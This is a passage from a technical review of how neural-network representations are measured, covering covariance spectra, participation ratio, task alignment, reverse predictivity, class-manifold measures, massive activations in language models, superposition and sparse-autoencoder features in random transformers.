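X contains the activation vectors, each scaled to length 1, Y contains the labels, and λ is 0.001. The inverse boosts weak directions. If the squared activations along a direction sum to s, the probe uses that direction at s/(s + λ) of full strength. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the squared activations in all directions sum to 50,000. A direction with a millionth of this total has an s of 0.05, and the probe uses it at 98% of full strength. But that direction typically changes the cosine between two images by about a millionth, so it has almost no effect on the nearest-neighbour probe.

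A long tail of weak directions can therefore help only one of the probes, even though both receive the same activations. Arputharaj and colleagues also warn that a high condition number can make the least-squares fit unstable. But instability would lower accuracy, so it can't by itself explain a positive correlation.

The power-law exponent α predicted performance less well. Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2022 that representations are best when α is close to 1, which implies that accuracy should fall as α moves away from 1 in either direction. Arputharaj and colleagues found no significant trend of this kind on any dataset, and a significant trend in the opposite direction on three. The correlation between α and accuracy also depended on the range of eigenvalues used in the fit. On Flowers-102, it was 0.32 when the fit ran from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the layer's width, and −0.29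 when it stopped at half the width.

### Recognising new classes

Training can remove variation that a later task needs. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several architectures on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. All the networks reached between 88% and 95% accuracy on test images. Chou and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear probes on new classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

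PR was computed within each CIFAR-10 class and then averaged, so it measured, for example, how pictures of dogs differ from one another. It was compared with two task-based measures, effective dimension and effective utility. Both come from a theory of how many random directions a flat boundary needs to separate the classes at least half the time, and both give extra weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. Effective dimension describes variation within classes, and effective utility falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

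All three measures correlated positively and consistently with accuracy on the new classes, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor. Chou and colleagues attribute poor transfer to features that are too specialised. A network that maps every dog to the same point, for example, has lost the information needed to distinguish breeds. The pattern did not hold for noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same. Accuracy on clean images was the best predictor there, though not always reliable.

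These findings are compatible with the benefit of low intrinsic dimension in the 260-model study, because Chou and colleagues measured linear spread within the classes a network had trained on, while Arputharaj and colleagues measured curved surfaces in the images of the new task.

Chou and colleagues also tested public models from the PyTorch library, which offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. When both task-based measures clearly favoured one set, the researchers predicted that it would do better on nine other datasets. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

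This contrast makes the geometric measures look more predictive than they are. They favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures in those comparisons, and the older weights usually transferred better. According to the study's results, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The task-based measures also show little sign of being better than PR for this purpose. All the geometric measures that Chou and colleagues tried, alone or in pairs, were right between 62% and 76% of the time.

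### Dimensionality and redundancy

Vision models with a higher PR tend to repeat less information across their units. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measured this redundancy by randomly splitting a layer's units into two halves, computing the distances between all pairs of images in each half, and checking how well the two halves agreed on which pairs were closest. Raju averaged this agreement over 30 splits. Across 170 vision models from 36 families, it was negatively correlated with PR on all six datasets, with an average correlation of −0.36.

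At one extreme, every unit carries an independent signal, so PR is high but the two halves have nothing in common. At the other, all the units carry different mixtures of the same few signals, so PR is low but either half is enough to recover the distances. Rotating the axes can make a stable layer unstable without changing PR.

Good transfer requires neither high PR nor high stability. On CIFAR-10, the DINOv2 family had the highest PR of the 36 families and the lowest stability, but it ranked second on an estimate of how well a linear model could predict the labels. Its successor, DINOv3, ranked 30th on PR and ninth on that estimate. On EuroSAT, DINOv3 ranked 29th on PR and fourth on the estimate.

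### Detecting collapse

Dimensionality is more clearly useful for detecting collapse. If a network gives nearly the same activations for every input, no probe can extract much information from them. If the centred activations vary only along one line, a probe gets just one number per input. A sudden fall in PR during training is therefore a good reason to inspect a network.

A PR close to 1 does not prove failure, because it can also occur when a useful direction has little variance or a few activations are very large. Leaving out centring can also falsely suggest failure. Arputharaj and colleagues found Self-Cluster values close to 1 mainly in supervised vision transformers, but these values may only reflect a large average activation.

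A high value does not guarantee quality either. Arputharaj and colleagues argue that RankMe cannot distinguish useful variance from noise, so noise in extra directions would raise it. Wang's experiment showed that the uncentred RankMe can rise even while fine-tuning is damaging a model.

### Telling trained networks from untrained ones

A pattern among trained models may not extend to untrained ones. Chou and colleagues found that networks with higher dimensionality within classes transferred better, but only among trained networks with similar accuracy. Untrained networks have very high dimensionality within classes but generalise poorly, so extending the trend to them would wrongly predict that they transfer best.

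The number of dimensions distinguishes trained from untrained networks in some settings. Chen and Bonner extracted 36,596 dimensions from 20 trained ResNet-18 networks but only 9,413 from 20 untrained ones. In the earlier time-series experiment, however, the untrained language model had the higher effective rank.

Even when training changes both dimensionality and performance, one change need not cause the other. Canatar and colleagues compared a trained and a random ResNet-50 on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The random network's eigenvalues fell off much faster. They used their formula to calculate the prediction error when the eigenvalues of one network were combined with the W_i of the other. The error was low whenever the W_i came from the trained network, whichever eigenvalues they used. The better predictions therefore came from a closer match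 between the network's components and the brain's responses, rather than from the change in the spectrum.

For the primary visual cortex, however, early layers gave better predictions than late ones mainly because of their eigenvalues. Prediction accuracy can also fail to show the effect of training. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that pretrained and randomly initialised vision models sometimes predict brain responses about equally well but recover different dimensions of those responses.

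## Whether the high-variance directions carry the task

A linear probe may need ten times as many examples to learn a task from one network as from another, even if the two networks have the same covariance spectrum. The difference comes from task alignment, the degree to which the high-variance components carry the information for the task. Researchers measure it by finding which components the task's target lies along, or by testing how much of the activations' variance the task explains.

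### Why strong components need fewer examples

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a formula for the error of kernel regression, a method that predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. If the similarity is the inner product of two activation vectors, kernel regression is the same as a linear probe with a penalty on large weights.

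The formula starts by writing the target as a weighted sum of the principal components, with W_i as the share of the target's variance that component i contributes. The error is then ΣW_iE_i, as in the earlier formula for brain recordings. If the labels contain no noise and there are P training examples,

$$E_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+P\lambda_i}\right)^2$$

where λ_i is the component's eigenvalue. The numbers κ and γ are the same for every component and depend only on the spectrum, P and the penalty. The fraction in brackets is the part of component i's contribution that the probe still misses on average. It shrinks as Pλ_i grows, so the probe learns the components with large eigenvalues first.

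A probe needs larger weights to use low-variance components. When several sets of weights fit the training examples, training yields the smallest, so the probe uses high-variance components where possible, even if the labels actually depend on a low-variance one.

Suppose two networks each have 10 components with a variance of 1 and 1,000 with a variance of 0.01. Both have a participation ratio (PR) of 39.6. In network A the target is one of the strong components, and in network B it is one of the weak ones. With almost no penalty, the formula gives these errors, as a percentage of the target's variance:

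| Training examples | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 110% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.02% | 52% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 1% |

Always predicting the average would give an error of 100%. A probe on network A reaches 1% error with 100 examples, and a probe on network B needs 1,000 examples to reach the same error.

Real targets usually lie on many components, so Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan add up the target's variance over the first k components, W_1 + … + W_k. For two targets and the same spectrum, if this sum is at least as high for the first target at every k, the first target's error is never higher than the second's, whatever the number of examples. This is because E_i is larger for weaker components, so moving part of a target to a stronger component can only reduce the error. Any part of the target that lies on no component acts like noise in the labels, and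 the error can then rise for a while as examples are added.

### Similar spectra and different learning curves

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the formula on handwritten digits, using a kernel that describes how a very wide two-layer network learns. The eigenvalues were very similar for pictures of 0s and 1s and for pictures of 8s and 9s. But the error fell much faster for telling 0s from 1s than for telling 8s from 9s, and the first few components accounted for more of the variance in the 0-versus-1 target. The measured errors closely matched the formula's predictions.

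The two tasks differed in their pictures as well as their labels. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2021) gives an example in which a single set of points is labelled in two ways. The points form two clusters on opposite sides of a circle, and the first component accounts for about 92% of the variance. One labelling separates the two clusters, and the other cuts each cluster in half along the second component. A flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly in both cases, but only the first labelling aligns with the high-variance direction.

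### Alignment in trained and random networks

Imani and colleagues trained networks of various depths and widths, with several optimisers and activation functions. In every setting, the labels aligned more closely with the strongest components of the trained network's last hidden layer than with those of the same network at random weights or of the raw inputs.

Alignment also rose in a network trained on shuffled labels. High alignment with the training labels therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything that applies to new inputs, so measuring alignment on held-out data is safer.

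Pretraining can improve alignment while spreading the variance over more directions. *More Than a Toy* (2022) compares pretrained and random image networks using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The paper fits two power laws. The kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−1−γ), where γ is now an exponent, and the squared coefficients linking the components to the target change as i^(−δ). The target's variance on component i is the product of the two, so it falls as i^(−1−γ−δ). With N examples, regression learns roughly the first N components. The error comes from the variance on the rest, which falls as N^(−γ−δ).

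| Images and network | Weights | γ | δ | Measured rate at which the error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.66 | −0.46 | 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Random | 0.48 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Pretrained | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

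Pretraining lowered γ in all three pairs, so the spectrum became flatter. That alone would have slowed learning, but δ rose by more than γ fell. On CIFAR-100, doubling the number of examples reduces the error by about 1% with random weights and 8% with pretrained ones.

These spectra are of the neural tangent kernel, not of activations. For activations, an experiment by Canatar and colleagues that swapped the eigenvalues of a trained and a random ResNet-50 supports the same conclusion. They also applied the PR formula to the terms W_iE_i to estimate how many components the probe's remaining error is spread over. In three of the four visual areas they studied, this number rose with training even though the total error fell.

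### Predicting the activations from the task

A target can lie entirely on a few components and still account for very little of a network's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore reverse the usual probe. Forward decoding predicts a set of factors, such as the positions of objects in a picture, from the activations. Reverse predictivity uses a linear map from the factors to predict the activations, and measures the share of the activation variance that it explains:

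$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-Bz-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

Here f is the activation vector, z contains the factors, and B and μ are the map and constant that fit best.

Predicting the factors from the activations can give very different results from doing the reverse. Suppose two factors each have their own direction with a variance of 1, and 1,000 other directions each have a variance of 0.1. A probe can decode both factors perfectly, but the factors explain only 2 of the 102 units of variance, so reverse predictivity is about 2%.

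For a single factor, reverse predictivity equals Σ W_i p_i, where p_i is the variance share of component i and W_i is the share of the factor's variance that component i explains. In the example with identical spectra, reverse predictivity is 5% for network A and 0.05% for network B, although forward decoding is perfect in both given enough examples.

The spectrum limits how high reverse predictivity can be. Predictions from r linearly independent factors can vary along at most r directions, and no r directions hold more variance than the top r principal components. The ceiling is therefore

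$$C_r=p_1+p_2+\dots+p_r$$

The ceiling for one factor is 5% in both networks A and B, so the target reaches all of that ceiling in A and only 1% of it in B. In the earlier two-class example, the class label has a reverse predictivity of 2.2% and a ceiling of 96.9%.

Kutluozen and colleagues use two further measures. The first, spectral concentration, rescales each of the top r components to a variance of 1 and averages the share of their variance that is linear in the factors. It measures how closely the leading components follow the factors, regardless of how much variance each component had before rescaling. The second, transfer, tests whether a probe trained on pictures in one visual style still works in another.

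A network is a linear world model of the factors if its activations are a linear function of them, apart from a small remainder. Such a network should score highly on all the measures. A low score on any of them therefore rules out a linear world model, but high scores do not prove that the network is one.

### A simulation with two hidden numbers

Kutluozen and colleagues first applied the measures to the simulation described earlier, in which two hidden numbers determine every input. They turned the two numbers into 256 inputs using fixed cosine waves with random directions and frequencies, then passed these through a ReLU network. They also tested whether a probe trained on hidden numbers near the centre of their range worked further out. The results at width 1,024 were:

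| Measure | Random weights | Trained | Trained with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse predictivity | about 20% | 79% | 99.6% |
| Variance in the top two components (the ceiling) | 25% | 80% | 99.57% |
| Spectral concentration | 71% | about 100% | 100% |
| Decoding outside the training range | 89% | about 100% | 100% |

These networks differ clearly in reverse predictivity but not in forward decoding. The random network's reverse predictivity was low mainly because its variance was spread over hundreds of components. Its top two components still mostly followed the hidden numbers, and it reached about four fifths of its ceiling. In narrower random networks, the leading components followed the hidden numbers less closely, with a spectral concentration of 31% at width 64 and 16% at width 4.

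In theory, the reverse predictivity of a random network could approach zero as it gets wider, but here it levelled off near 20%. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the plateau to the networks' finite width. The inputs seem a more likely cause, because the hidden numbers already explain 24.5% of the variance in the 256 cosine waves. A random ReLU layer preserves a linear part of its input at any width, as the kernel expansion for random weights showed.

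### Cartoon scenes in two styles

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals. Half are in an underwater style called AquaWorld and half in a Western style called WestWorld. The 12 factors in this collection, SVG-World, are the horizontal position and depth of each figure. The next table compares pretrained DINOv3 with its random version, using the single vector of 768 numbers that the network produces to summarise an image:

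| Measure | Pretrained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Forward decoding | 91% | 66% |
| Reverse predictivity | 18% | 2% |
| Share of the ceiling reached (AquaWorld) | 35% | 5% |
| Spectral concentration | 26% | 3% |

Forward decoding scores depend on the probe's penalty. With a fixed penalty instead of one chosen by cross-validation, the random network scored only 33%, because its total variance is much smaller. Reverse predictivity hardly changed.

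The pretrained network also concentrates its information about positions in fewer components. On AquaWorld, 17 components held 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with 55 to 59 in the randomly initialised versions.

All six transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tested had higher reverse predictivity with pretrained weights than with random weights, by 15 to 24 percentage points. But from the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, forward decoding rose from 86% to 91% while reverse predictivity fell from 26% to 17%, so better decoding didn't always go with a larger share of the variance. Larger models may represent more things besides the positions.

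The advantage of pretraining looks less impressive when compared with the raw pictures. When Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, the positions explained 17% of the pixel variance and reached 42% of the ceiling, about the same as for the pretrained DINOv3 features. The gap between pretrained and random networks may therefore arise largely because the random transformer weakens a pattern in the pixels that the pretrained one keeps.

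The results for transfer between styles are mixed. With features averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the pretrained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Kutluozen and colleagues call pretraining's contribution style-invariant because the gap between the networks did not shrink. That seems too strong, because the pretrained network's own accuracy fell considerably. A probe on the summary vector explained only 16% of the variance in position in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, even after they rescaled its predictions to suit the new style. For CLIP, the random version transferred almost as well as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.34, and a random ResNet-50 transferred better than its pretrained version.

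### Photographs of faces

The same comparison on 20,000 photographs from CelebA used 40 yes-or-no attributes of each picture as factors:

| Features | Weights | Reverse predictivity | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, summary vector | Pretrained | 17% | 61% | 28% |
| DINOv3, summary vector | Random | 7% | 98% | 7% |
| DINOv3, patch average | Pretrained | 25% | 68% | 36% |
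| DINOv3, patch average | Random | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| CLIP | Pretrained | 19% | 69% | 28% |
| CLIP | Random | 11% | 99.6% | 11% |

Dividing by the ceiling matters because the random networks have nearly all of their variance in the top 40 components. Forty factors could therefore explain almost all of that variance, but the attributes explain only about a tenth. Among the pretrained encoders, CLIP has a higher reverse predictivity than DINOv3's summary vector, but both reach 28% of their ceilings.

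Spectral concentration was 15% to 17% in the pretrained encoders and 2% to 3% in the random ones. The leading components of the pretrained encoders are thus more closely related to the attributes, but most of their variance reflects other factors, plausibly pose, lighting and background.

### When the random network scores higher

On three collections of simple artificial images, reverse predictivity often favoured the random network:

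| Images | Encoder | Weights | Forward decoding | Reverse predictivity | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | Pretrained | 42% | 9% | 11% |
| dSprites | DINOv3 | Random | 16% | 61% | 74% |
| dSprites | CLIP | Pretrained | 30% | 17% | 25% |
| dSprites | CLIP | Random | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | Pretrained | 96% | 11% | 15% |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | Random | 96% | 67% | 72% |
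| 3D Shapes | CLIP | Pretrained | 96% | 15% | 25% |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | Random | 97% | 90% | 91% |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | Pretrained | 85% | 19% | 53% |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | Random | 61% | 40% | 42% |
| MPI3D | CLIP | Pretrained | 76% | 14% | 41% |
| MPI3D | CLIP | Random | 51% | 9% | 9% |

On dSprites and MPI3D, pretrained DINOv3 decodes the factors better than its randomly initialised version but has lower reverse predictivity. CLIP doesn't show this reversal on either dataset. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained and random networks decode the factors about equally well, but both random networks have much higher reverse predictivity.

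A random network can have high reverse predictivity if one simple factor explains nearly all of its variance. Suppose there are five factors. In a random network, object size has a variance of 9 along one direction, and four directions unrelated to any factor have a variance of 0.25 each. A probe can decode only size, so forward decoding averages 20%, but size explains 9 of the 10 units of variance, so reverse predictivity is 90%. In a pretrained network, each of the five factors has a variance of 1, and five unrelated directions have a variance of 9 each. A probe can decode every factor, but the factors explain only 5 of the 50 units of variance, so reverse predictivity is 10%.

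Dividing by the ceiling does not correct this example, because the ceilings are similar, at 100% and 90%. The same is true of DINOv3 on dSprites, where the ceilings are 82% for the random network and 81% for the pretrained one. On MPI3D the ceilings differ much more, at 96% and 35%, and the pretrained network scores higher after dividing by the ceiling.

The random DINOv3 networks have a low PR on all three collections. In pictures of one object against a plain background, position, size and colour can cause most of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, these factors explain 84% of the variance in the shrunken pictures, so they can also explain much of a random network's variance if its output stays close to its input. That explanation works less well for dSprites, where the factors explain only 21% of the pixel variance but 61% of the variance in the random DINOv3. The random network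 may respond mostly to overall brightness, which depends on the size of the white shape.

### Choosing and encoding the factors

Reverse predictivity depends on which factors the researcher includes. The main analysis of the artificial images left out categories such as object shape, so any variance that followed shape counted against the network. When Kutluozen and colleagues added the categories for DINOv3, the random network's lead fell from 52 to 29 percentage points on dSprites but grew from 21 to 48 on MPI3D.

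Reverse predictivity also depends on how a factor is written as numbers. Suppose a network's activations move evenly around a circle as an object's hue goes from red through green and blue back to red. Reverse predictivity is 100% if the researcher describes the hue by the sine and cosine of its angle, but only 30% if the researcher uses a single number from 0 to 1, because a straight line then has to approximate the circle.

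The choice of encoding changed some conclusions. On 3D Shapes, which includes several hues, pretrained DINOv3 was 56 points behind its random version with sines and cosines, but 7 points ahead with single numbers. CLIP's lead on MPI3D also became a deficit under other encodings. The direction of the difference was the same under all three encodings for only four of the six combinations of transformer and image collection. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the measure as a score of an encoder's quality.

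### Curved and low-variance codes

A network can also score low when it represents a factor very precisely. In the earlier example of narrowly tuned neurons, one angle determines all the activity. But if the width of the tuning curves is 1% of the circle, the sine and cosine of the angle explain only about 7% of the variance. The rest lies in higher-frequency waves, which the angle also determines but which are not linear functions of its sine and cosine.

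Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also give little weight to factors that are rarely active or have little variance. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest transfer tests and sparse autoencoders for such factors, and nonlinear methods for curved codes.

*Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) presents a nonlinear method for estimating the task-relevant dimension. It takes two paired datasets, such as a network's activations and the quantities to be predicted. Neural networks compress each dataset to k dimensions and estimate the mutual information between the compressed versions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The task-relevant dimension is the smallest k beyond which this estimate stops rising.

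In one test, Gulati and colleagues passed a single hidden variable through nonlinear maps to produce 500-dimensional data, and the method correctly found one dimension. Adding noise lowered the estimated information but did not change the dimension. They tested the method on artificial data, simulated magnets and videos of pendulums, so its accuracy on pretrained encoders is unknown. The method counts the relevant dimensions but does not measure how much of the activation variance they explain.

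### What class-manifold measures add

When reverse predictivity uses class labels as factors, it measures only how much variance lies between the class averages, not how easily a flat boundary separates the classes. GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) measures how easily they separate by treating all the activations for one class as a single object, called a class manifold. The effective dimension and utility that Chou and colleagues used to predict transfer are GLUE measures.

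GLUE is based on the critical dimension, N_crit, which is the number of random directions that a flat boundary needs to separate the classes at least half the time. For P classes,

$$N_{\mathrm{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

D is the effective dimension of the variation within classes, R is the size of that variation relative to the class centres, and Ψ is the utility. With two classes, D = 10 and R = Ψ = 1, N_crit is 10. Halving only D lowers N_crit to 5, and halving only R lowers it to 4.

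The values of D and R come from anchor points, an idea from *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017). *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) compares anchor points to support vectors, the examples that determine where a classifier puts its boundary.

GLUE also measures how the classes are arranged relative to each other. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes two such measures. Centre alignment is high when the centres of different classes lie in similar directions, which makes the classes harder to separate. Axis alignment is high when the classes vary along similar directions. Canatar and Chung extend the underlying theory from classes to continuous quantities, such as an angle, by counting how many examples a linear model can fit within a chosen tolerance.

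Related measures can detect differences that depend on the labels. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained with and without labels. The networks trained with labels had smaller, lower-dimensional class manifolds that were easier to separate. In the networks trained without labels, different classes varied along more similar directions. This difference in alignment disappeared when the researchers assigned the pictures to classes at random.

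## Whether variance shows what a network represents and uses

A direction can hold most of a layer's variance and have no effect on the network's output. Suppose the network's next step is a weighted sum of the activations, with weight w_i along principal component i. A component with eigenvalue λ_i then adds w_i²λ_i to the variance of the sum. A component with a variance of 100 and a weight of 0 adds nothing, while one with a variance of 1 and a weight of 5 adds 25. The covariance spectrum contains the λ_i but not the w_i, so we can't tell from it alone which components affect the output.

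Researchers who treat a large variance share as a sign of importance therefore assume something about the weights. It is just as risky to take a low participation ratio (PR) as a sign of an interpretable code, or to assume that any structure a random network lacks must be meaningful.

### Equal accuracy with unequal variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks computed both from the same last hidden layer, and their outputs were perfectly accurate on new examples.

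Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one about 5%. These percentages are the reverse predictivity of each feature alone. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Judging by the plot, the network had not learned the hard feature at all.

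Training probably contributed more to the hard feature than to the easy one, despite the hard feature's small share of the variance, because a linear probe could already read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

Two causes explain most of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. One is that networks learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The units for these intermediate steps vary with the inputs, but not in the same way as the final answer. When the researchers included this variance by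 predicting the activations from every combination of the relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both at once.

Features present in only 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. This is partly because the variance of a yes-or-no feature is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, so the rarer feature explains about a third as much variance even if it moves the activations equally far. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier features tended to explain more variance.

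These biases are too inconsistent to correct for. In some image networks with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. In small networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that one of the networks used both features. They took the difference between the average activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Moving the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged. The same worked for the easy feature, but it took a larger shift, as the variances imply.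 For a feature present in half the examples, the explained variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the two averages. With shares of 50% for the easy feature and 5% for the hard one, the easy feature's distance is √10, or about 3.2, times the hard feature's.

Ignoring variance altogether would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network had only two outputs, so all but at most two directions in its last hidden layer had to be irrelevant to its behaviour. Variance can also matter for later learning. When both features predicted a label reliably and equally well, new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

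### Large activations that carry no content

A language model can depend on the size of its very large activations even when it doesn't need them to vary. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, setting four such activations in Llama 2 7B to zero lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%. Setting four activations of typical size to zero did no harm. Setting the four large ones to their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 69%, so they act as constants that the model depends on.

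The same measurements show that a variance share can be misleading. Across texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while three smaller ones had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. If the other 4,095 units at that token all had a standard deviation of 0.6, the unit with the largest activation would account for 93% of the variance even after centring. Yet fixing the large activations at their averages, which removes this variance, made no difference to accuracy.

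Size does not reliably predict importance either. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Large activations set to zero | Set to their average |
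|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.1 | 8,977 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 18,441 | 7.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.9 | 110 | 10.9 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

In all these models, the activations met the same definition, a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. So although leaving outlier tokens out of a PR calculation often makes sense for measurement, it doesn't show whether the model needs them.

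### Many features in few directions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, so a low PR doesn't necessarily mean that the layer's code is simple. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks and called it superposition. It also showed that a network can compute with features stored this way.

Three features can share two directions if their vectors point 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of the activations with that feature's vector:

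| Active features | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A ReLU unit turns negative readings into zeros, so the next layer recovers a single active feature exactly. With two active features, it still identifies the right ones, but at half strength. With all three active, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as when no feature is active.

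If exactly one feature is active at a time and all three are equally common, PR is 2. Neither axis corresponds to a feature. For example, features 2 and 3 have the same value on the horizontal axis.

Wider layers have room for many more features. In a 100-unit layer, 1,000 features with random directions typically have cosines of about 0.1 with one another. If five are active at full strength, they change the reading of any other feature by about 0.1 × √5 = 0.22, which is small compared with a true reading of 1. If 100 are active, the change is about 1 and the readings become unreliable. PR cannot exceed 100 in either case, so it can't measure how many features there are.

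Superposition also makes rare features easy to miss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that small networks tend to represent frequent features better. Even if a rare feature's vector is as long as a frequent one's, it adds little variance. A feature active for one input in 10,000 has about 1/2,500 of the variance of one active for half of all inputs.

### A style classifier with one dominant component

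In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) give an example where PR hardly changes while the information in a layer changes a lot. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, to tell which of two English Bible translations a passage came from. In one version of the training data, the two translations covered entirely different passages, so the subject of a passage was a clue to its translation. In another, they covered the same passages, so only style could distinguish them. Four other versions had intermediate amounts of overlap.

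The researchers measured how much content the classifier's last hidden layer retained by training a linear map for each translation and trying to match passages with their counterparts in the other translation.

| Passages shared in training | PR | Effective rank | Correct matches | Accuracy when content is no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.24 | Above 70% | 55% |
| All | 1.13 | 1.49 | Below 10% | 87% |

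The first principal component held at least about 94% of the variance in all six versions, so the content must have depended largely on the remaining few percent. This concentration is unsurprising for a two-class classifier, since complete class collapse would give a PR of 1. PR even rose slightly as the content became harder to recover.

PR also didn't show which classifier had learned style. The one trained without shared passages reached 95% accuracy when content was still a clue, but did little better than guessing when it wasn't. These results come from one model with two classes, and a pretrained network with a PR of 20 or 50 might show such a change more clearly.

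### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are used to find features in superposition. Heap and colleagues showed that language models can often describe these features as accurately in random transformers as in trained ones, so an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that training added it.

They suggest two reasons. Text may already consist of sparse features, which random weights pass on. If an activation vector x is a sum of a few feature vectors f_j with strengths a_j, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

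$$Wx=\sum_j a_j\,(Wf_j)$$

The vectors change, but the same features are active with the same strengths. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. In a small test, passing word vectors or even random noise through an untrained two-layer network made them easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct.

Another control also suggests that the description scores depend heavily on the inputs. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random weights with consistent token vectors therefore scored much better than trained weights without them. The researchers conclude only that these scores do not show that autoencoders find anything learned in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing learned there. In their smaller models, the scores were better for the trained version.

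Later work using other methods found clearer differences. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's own units, without training an autoencoder. Of 175 known features, none passed the detection threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 passed in a random Mistral 7B. A search without predefined features found one candidate across the three random models, and its tokens had no common meaning.

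This is compatible with the autoencoder results, because random weights scatter the input's features along arbitrary directions, which an autoencoder can learn but a search of individual units would miss. The control also used only one random seed per model.

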